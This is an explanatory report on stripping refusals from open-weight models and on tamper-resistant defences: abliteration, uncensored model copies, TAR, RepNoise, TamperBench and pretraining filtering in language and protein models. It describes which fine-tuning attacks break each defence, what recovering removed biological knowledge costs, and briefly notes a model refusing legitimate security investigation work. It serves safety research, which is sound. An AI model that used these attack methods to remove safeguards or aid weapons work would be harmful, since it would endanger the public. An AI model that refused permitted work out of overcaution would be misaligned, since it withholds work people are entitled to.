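These results don't show that safeguards can be removed equally cleanly from every model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that abliteration is uncertain at frontier scale and in many cases degrades the model. A score of 3 on a refusal benchmark doesn't measure this damage, because a model that answers with nonsense could also score 3. To find out what an attacker gains, a tester has to measure the modified model's competence as well as how often it complies.

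### One modified copy can serve many people

Removing refusals used to require the skills of a senior data scientist, according to Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice. He told the American broadcaster NPR that people can now do it on a laptop costing about $400. Most users don't even have to do that, because someone else has already published a modified copy of the model.

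In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, NPR reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That would average about 3,700 downloads per model, but the figures are his own, and the number of downloads is not the number of users, because one person may download a model several times and automated systems also download models.

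In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised their models as uncensored or without safeguards. This category is much broader than NPR's because it covers every method of removal and relies on uploaders' claims. Several repositories may also hold versions of the same model. The difference between NPR's count of 6,000 and this one, made a few months later, therefore doesn't measure growth. NPR's own figures, which show a tenfold increase since 2024, are a better guide to the trend.

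Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular models were online less than three days after release, and within a day for one Alibaba model. The organization ran one of the abliterated Alibaba copies on a laptop.

Once one person has removed a model's refusals, others can copy the modified model for almost nothing. If removal takes $10,000 worth of work and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is $1 per user. Making removal ten times as expensive would raise this to only $10. The higher cost could still help if nobody who could afford it was willing to share the result. That seems unlikely for refusals, because many hobbyists enjoy removing them and give the results away. A group that had spent months teaching a model a dangerous new skill might have more reason to keep the model secret.

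Many people who publish or use these copies have no harmful purpose. Schwartz lists cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and a researcher at an American counterterrorism consortium told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. The maker of the removal tool objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face made the narrower point to CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Hugging Face's own experience gives his point some support, since the company ran into overcautious refusals when it investigated the break-in on its servers. The number of modified models therefore indicates how available they are, but it is a poor measure of how many people misuse them.

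### From an answer to an attack

Tech Against Terrorism says that its benchmark measures whether a model supplies the requested answer, not whether anyone could use it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organization found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a model that runs on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. NPR describes one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to plan a bombing.

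The number of steps between a model's output and harm depends on the kind of harm. Abusive images are harmful in themselves, and Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A fraudulent email only has to be sent. A biological weapon takes many more steps. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, after which an attacker still has to obtain materials; design, build and test the agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it.

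Like the probability of an answer, the chance of completing such a pathway is a product, in this case of the chances of completing each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding the necessary information and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000. A model that supplies the information perfectly raises it to 1 in 1,000, so a model that provides only information can at most double the risk. But if the model also doubles the attacker's chances at each of three later steps, the overall chance becomes 16 times the original. Much of the disagreement about biological risk is over whether models help with those later steps.

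In 2024 researchers at RAND reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Those models are now several generations old, and others at RAND were soon more pessimistic. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn against assuming that novices will fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually acquire at the laboratory bench. They want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide a user through the key parts of the work, which is a better measure of risk than whether it answers at all.

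AI agents may also lower the barrier by reducing the expertise a person needs to use specialised biological software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models could carry out initial interactions with such software. This does not show that agents can produce a working design, which is much harder, and the researchers call for targeted tests of whether they can. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in biology, though capabilities were advancing very fast.

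A model could also affect whether someone attempts an attack at all. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra lists motivational barriers alongside technical and operational ones. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher who spoke to NPR, was more worried by the encouraging tone of some abliterated models than by the information they gave. He imagined an isolated person whose only company is a chatbot that praises a plan for a bombing. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and a refusal benchmark would not detect it.

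Removing refusals matters more for some attackers than for others. In its strategy for preventing biological attacks, RAND (2026) suggests that cutting off access to information and key materials may be enough to stop a lone individual with few resources. A state programme has its own experts, so a chatbot's refusal would barely hinder it. The lone individual is therefore the attacker refusals could have stopped, and also the one who benefits most from a modified copy that somebody else has made. For that person, getting the materials is now likely to be the harder obstacle.

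## Can training make safeguards that survive fine-tuning?

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't prepare the model for further training by someone who wants to remove those refusals. In 2023 the computer scientist Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed preparing models for this too, by looking for weights that would make it hard to teach the model a harmful task. They called the result a self-destructing model.

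The technique comes from meta-learning, which judges weights by how the model performs after more training. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model can learn many new tasks quickly, but Henderson and colleagues wanted a bad starting point. Ideally, someone could fine-tune the book model on hundreds of spoilers and still not get the murderers' names out of it. Henderson's team ran its experiments on BERT-style models, an older kind that mostly classifies text, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025).

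In 2024 Domenic Rosati and colleagues tried a different approach called representation noising, or RepNoise. They trained a model so that harmful questions and answers produced activations resembling random noise in every layer, which should leave little information for an attacker's fine-tuning to use. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the RepNoise model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence.

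### Unlearning and its usual test

RepNoise resembles unlearning, in which the developer sorts text into a forget set and a retain set. For the book model, the forget set would be the final chapters and the retain set would be everything else. Some unlearning methods increase the model's prediction error on the forget set, while others scramble the model's activations on that text. With either kind, the developer also trains the model on the retain set to limit the damage to its other abilities.

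Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous information, but not the hazardous information itself. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25 per cent.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Without any safeguard, the model answered 70.5 per cent of the biology questions correctly. A method called LLMU reduced this to 29.9 per cent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.3 per cent. In one test, the attack largely undid LLMU in fewer than 20 steps.

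### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with unlearning and then tries to make it last. The first stage scrambles the activations for restricted text. The second repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, fine-tune the model on restricted material for up to 64 steps, as an attacker might.
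2. Score the attacked model on other restricted text, and calculate how its weights would have to change for the attack to have failed.
3. Score the original model on ordinary text, and calculate how its weights would have to change to preserve its useful skills.
4. Combine the two changes, apply them to the original weights and discard the attacked version.

In the last step, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because calculating the exact effect of a change in the original weights would mean tracing it through all 64 steps of fine-tuning, which takes too much memory and computation. Suppose a model had a single weight, and the attack moved it from 2.0 to 0.5. If the attacked model would be less useful to the attacker at 0.6, TAR assumes that starting from 2.1 would have led to 0.6, and moves the original weight upwards.

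Simulating many separate attacks would also take a lot of compute, so Tamirisa and colleagues score the model at several points during each simulated attack. A 64-step attack then also serves as a 16-step and a 32-step attack.

The loop searches for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

| Symbol | Meaning |
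|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer will publish |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attack, drawn at random from a set of training attacks |
| E | The average over those attacks |
| D_TR | The restricted text used to score the attacked model |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the attack has failed |
| D_retain | Ordinary text covering skills that the model should keep |
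| L_retain | The retain loss, a number that is low when those skills are intact |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | Two positive numbers that set how much each part counts |

The first part concerns the model after an attack and the second concerns it before one. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1. The retain loss is itself a sum, averaged over pieces of ordinary text x:

L_retain = average of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ]

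L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token. The symbol h_θ(x) stands for the activations that x produces in the current model, and h_θ₀(x) for those it produced before the loop began, when the weights were θ₀. The squared double bars give the squared distance between them. The second term therefore penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the model learned to produce an enormous error during the first few steps of the simulated attack and a low one after that, so an attacker only had to continue. They switched to entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

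entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all options. If the book model gives each of four suspects a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible for four options. If it gives the gardener 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, so the training favours weights that leave the model as uncertain as possible after an attack. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of the attack.

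TAR can also protect refusals. L_TR then rewards a model that still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. The figures after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The last column shows scores on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject, without and with TAR.

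| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, which the attacks mostly undid. But the results behind the biology average varied widely. Accuracy stayed at 30 per cent or below against 18 of the 26 attacks and reached 60 per cent or more against four, close to the unprotected model's 70.5 per cent.

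TAR works best against attacks like the ones it simulates. After one kind of attack broke an earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the training, and average accuracy after such attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. They present this as evidence that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them, although this works only before release.

The gain for refusals was much smaller. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against the ordinary Llama model and 74.5 per cent against a RepNoise model.

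This protection lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. Using TAR to protect refusals lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. Users can still fine-tune a TAR model for harmless purposes. Training the biology-protected model on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its score on the restricted questions by only 2. But if a user's data contains restricted material, as a university biology department's easily could, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly at everything.

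### Why the retests came out differently

Qi, Henderson and colleagues at Princeton and Google published their retests of RepNoise and TAR in December 2024. At the time, TAR's developers claimed, based on 28 attacks, that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The team tested the published models, at first with the original code, and varied small details of the attacks.

The RepNoise evaluation had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues ran the attack five times, changing only the order, the most harmful result almost matched that of the undefended model in two of the three set-ups they tried. They also repeated three published attacks on TAR. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had brought accuracy back to only about 45 per cent. In the repeats, the highest accuracy across five runs exceeded 60 per cent for each attack.

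An attacker can try again, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard is durable. If each attempt has a hypothetical 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem and traced it to the software that loads the training data. They had set it to vary the order of the data, but the setting had no effect, so the tests repeated orders already used in training. After they corrected this, the protection held consistently for 500 steps and varied between runs after that. The final paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, therefore claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps. The figure of "thousands" that some people quote comes from an earlier version.

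Using standard training software instead of the original code made the attacks more reliable, as did minor changes to the training settings. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by destabilising the first few steps of an attacker's fine-tuning. If so, an attacker can bypass most of the protection by keeping those steps stable.

They also found evidence that neither method had removed what it was supposed to. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, the material it was meant to keep, largely restored its accuracy on the restricted biology questions. As with the murderers' names in the previous section, knowledge that returns without being retaught was probably never removed. If unlearning only hides knowledge, a low score on WMDP shows little more than that the model doesn't give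 the right answers under the test's conditions.

An early version of the TAR model showed how narrow those conditions can be. It scored no better than guessing on the standard test, but above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues then removed restricted material they had found in their retain set and retrained the model. The gap disappeared, but the new version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

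The remaining disagreement is over whether to report a safeguard's average result across attacks or its worst. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier TAR paper, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and both largely broke the safeguard. Those two make up about 7 per cent of the average, but an attacker who knows about them will use nothing else. The average is more informative about people who fine-tune a model for their own purposes and might damage the safeguard by accident. For deliberate misuse, Qi and colleagues' case for reporting the worst result seems right to me, since the attacker chooses which attack to use.

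### TamperBench: many models, many attacks

Each team had chosen its own attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the defences properly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI test in which every model's safeguards failed, put 21 open-weight models through the same nine attacks. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

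The researchers used StrongREJECT to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that condition and maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59 to 18 per cent.

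Even with the condition, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and LoRA, which needs less compute, averaged 0.81. Ordinary post-training slightly lowered the scores of attacked Qwen3 models and slightly raised those of most Llama 3 models, so it made no consistent difference.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already given defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18 per cent before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The loss was much larger than the 10.6 points in the TAR paper, probably in part because MMLU-Pro is a harder test. A defence called CRL preserved the model's abilities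 and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7 and 9 per cent, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

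Most of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. In preliminary tests, though, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version, so size alone doesn't seem to help. The experiments concern refusals, so they provide little evidence about models that never learned the hazardous material.

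### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

A model that resists for 400 steps and then gives way is harder to misuse than one that gives way at step 50, but a test at step 500 would score them the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each step t they multiply two numbers:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores over the whole attack. The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed presumably divide the area by the number of steps.

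Here are two invented models, each measured three times.

| Step | Model A: safety × capability | Model B: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 |
| 200 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 |

We can estimate the area by averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplying each average by the 100 steps between them, and adding the results. For model A this gives 39 + 28 = 67, and dividing by 200 steps gives 0.335. For model B it gives 26.25 + 7.5 = 33.75, or about 0.17 after the same division. Model B's answers never reveal any more biology, but its score is low because the attack ruins its other abilities.

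Whether that should count against model B depends on who is fine-tuning it. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that any loss of general ability in an attacked model harms only the attacker, and a self-destructing model is designed to become useless when someone tampers with it. But the attacks in TamperTest resemble what an honest biologist might do to adapt a model, and the biologist would also end up with a useless model.

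TAR came last of the eleven models, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. That difference is too small to mean much, because changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022 and each test had only 100 questions. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which has no special tamper defence, came first with 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data might explain this, but they didn't test it.

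Safeguards that resist fine-tuning also don't necessarily resist other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that they can fail against changes that need no training.

### How expensive would removal have to be?

People who work on these defences don't usually claim the defences are unbreakable. The subtitle of Henderson and colleagues' paper refers to increasing the costs of harmful uses, and Tamirisa and colleagues write that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and that it should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues accept that a partial defence can be useful if its developers state what it withstands. They compare it to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

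Making safeguards slower to remove helps only if others use the extra time, for example to repair the software flaws that the model could help to exploit. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a model at home. A delay of a few hours would therefore achieve very little.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to cost. If a step takes ten seconds on a server that rents for $20 an hour (both figures are invented), 500 steps cost about $28, 5,000 steps cost about $280, and 40 attempts at 5,000 steps each cost about $11,000. Each step would cost more on a larger model, but the difference between hundreds and thousands of steps, which caused so much argument over TAR, would hardly affect a funded group.

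The cost of removing a safeguard has a natural upper limit, which is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out attackers who could spend a significant fraction of that, because such attackers could build their own model without safeguards. If a leading model cost $200 million to train, a safeguard that cost 1 per cent of that, or $2 million, to remove would stop the hobbyists who now publish modified models within days of a release, and most groups that would want to share the result. The experiments on TAR and in TamperBench don't come close to demonstrating a removal cost that high.

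The attacker will also compare how hard it is to remove the safeguard with how hard it is to use an alternative. If another developer has published an equally capable model with ordinary refusals, the attacker can use that one, and the first developer's harder-to-remove safeguard protects nobody. The safeguard begins to matter when the protected model can do something dangerous that no unprotected model can, or when other developers adopt similar safeguards. Every practical way of removing it also has to be hard, because the attacker will choose the easiest.

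Safeguards need much less protection against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of the basic version of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Every version of the defence failed against full-strength attacks. A bookshop whose reviews include a few spoilers is in much the same position as the weak attacker. It does not want to break the safeguard and will not try 40 different settings, so such a defence could be enough to keep its model from giving away endings.

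## Does leaving hazardous data out of training last longer?

The defences in the previous section try to hide or scramble hazardous material the model has already learned. If the developer instead filters that material out of the pretraining data, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

### How a filter picks documents

Suppose the developer of the book model wants to remove every text that reveals who the murderer is. Reviews, essays and forum posts reveal endings too, so the developer has to remove more than the final chapters. A training collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the developer can use a cascade like the ones that screen outputs. A keyword search flags every document in the collection that contains, say, both "detective" and "confesses". A small classifier then checks whether each flagged document reveals an ending or only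 reports a real court case.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter like this for biology. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subjects of the WMDP biology questions. Documents in the model's training data that contained at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which had been trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so it used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

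Nobody who downloads the model can switch this filter off, because the developer applied it to the data before training the model. If the filter misses a hazardous document, the model may learn the contents, and the developer would have to train a new model to fix that. Deleting a harmless document usually does much less damage, so O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training documents.

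The last phase of training used a smaller collection of more specialised text. The keyword search alone removed 9.4 per cent of it, and the search and classifier together removed 5.0 per cent. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, which suggests that a keyword list is a crude filter.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" to a model and rarely alters the abilities underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering experiments, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users must use an interface that the developer monitors.

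In the earlier example, fine-tuning on fifty endings brought back five hundred other names because the model still had them. If the model had never been trained on any of the endings, fifty examples would teach it only fifty names, and the attacker would have to find the rest and train on those too.

The argument is weaker when the model can work out the missing facts from those it has learned. Much hazardous biology builds on ordinary textbook biology, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless to students and doctors.

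### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one using unfiltered data and others using filtered versions of it. Because the models were otherwise alike, the researchers could attribute differences between them to the filtering.

The researchers first had to fix the test, because choosing the longest answer every time scores 46 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For another version, with 1,076 questions, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

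On this second version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, reduced the scores further.

Filtering resisted fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly disabled circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use is therefore unlikely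 to restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

The 10,000-step attack used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion that the model had already processed in training. Since extra steps cost an attacker very little, O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. They suggest that a suitable fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

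The team also tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology to the training data. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions, so a higher score on such a test doesn't always mean more knowledge.

### Filters that made less difference

Anthropic has tried a similar method on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that it reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to random guessing and preserved useful skills. If this means that filtering removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, a model that scored 55 per cent on four-option questions would drop to 45 per cent, still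 well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Filtering had no obvious effect at OpenAI. The company reduced the share of biology-related data in the training of gpt-oss, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected gpt-oss to do worse than o4-mini on biology, but it didn't. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also saw a possible advantage, because if reducing the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding it back. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since reducing the amount of data is a weaker measure than removing it, but it shows that a developer can filter its data without achieving the intended effect.

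Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a technical question requires precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request does not. A developer could use filtering to keep the endings out of the book model, but probably not to make the model polite.

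### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4 per cent of biological AI models other than large language models have any safeguards. Those that do usually rely on filtering hazardous data out of training.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions tested such filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. They used four increasingly broad filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more.

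| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 per cent |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88 per cent |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26 per cent |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11 per cent |

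Filtering mainly damaged predictions about viral proteins. The researchers used each model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared that ranking with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 among models trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Filtering therefore reduced the correlation for viral proteins more in larger models, mostly because larger unfiltered models ranked those mutations more accurately.

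The loss also varied by virus family. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average could overestimate the protection against a particular virus.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. It slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but by far less than it improved those for viral ones. Some of the ability to predict viral proteins came back even without the removed data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, although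 the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33 per cent of the gap.

### What recovery costs

The researchers counted the arithmetic operations that recovery took and converted them into the cost of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. They assumed that training uses 34 per cent of this:

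H100-hours = operations / (989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600)

One H100-hour therefore provides about 1.21 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). The largest model took the most compute to recover, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, or about 12 to 20 H100-hours. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning, so they know only that recovery happened between two of them.

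The table shows the same conversion for the smaller models. All figures are for the broadest filter and for predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins.

| Parameters | Operations for full recovery (exaFLOPs) | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | About $14 to $15 |
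| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | About $47 to $79 |

The researchers think the cost of recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to rise a long way. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about $5,000 to $8,000 for a model 100 times larger than their biggest. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which means training the largest protein model took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs. Recovery took less than half of 1 per cent of that. Even 1 per cent of the training cost, which came to $2 million in the previous section's example, would be about $190 here.

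These costs assume the attacker already has suitable data. The researchers consider this reasonable for proteins, because most relevant sequences are in public databases. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain. They also tested only one kind of attack, and cheaper ones may exist.

The study gives a similar estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which the protein researchers interpret as the total for all four runs. They estimate that one full fine-tuning run would need close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They describe this as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted such an attack. The $50 is better understood as the cost of the attack O'Brien and colleagues tested, and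 fully reversing the safeguard might cost more.

For a language model, computing would probably be a minor expense. If the data cost $30,000, in line with O'Brien and colleagues' rough guess, doubling the computing bill from $50 to $100 would raise the total by less than 0.2 per cent. But once somebody has assembled and shared the data, the next attacker pays only for the computing.

### Evo 2 and viruses it had not seen

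Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA and other genetic sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, out of the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used their test suite, BioRiskEval, to measure how much of the missing knowledge the 7-billion-parameter version could recover.

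The researchers fine-tuned the model on all but one of the species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and tested it on the one left out. In both genera they tried, after 50 fine-tuning steps the model predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless material from its original training. This took 0.72 H100-hours, which costs less than $3 at $4 an hour. An attacker would therefore not need every sequence the developer had removed, since sequences from a sample of related species could be enough.

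Fine-tuning helped much less when the training data came from more distant relatives. When the researchers left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps reduced the prediction error for one genus by about 20 per cent, but it was still above the error for harmless sequences. For another genus, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The protein study also found that narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. Both results suggest that controlling access to data on a dangerous family could delay an attacker, provided that data on close relatives is not freely available.

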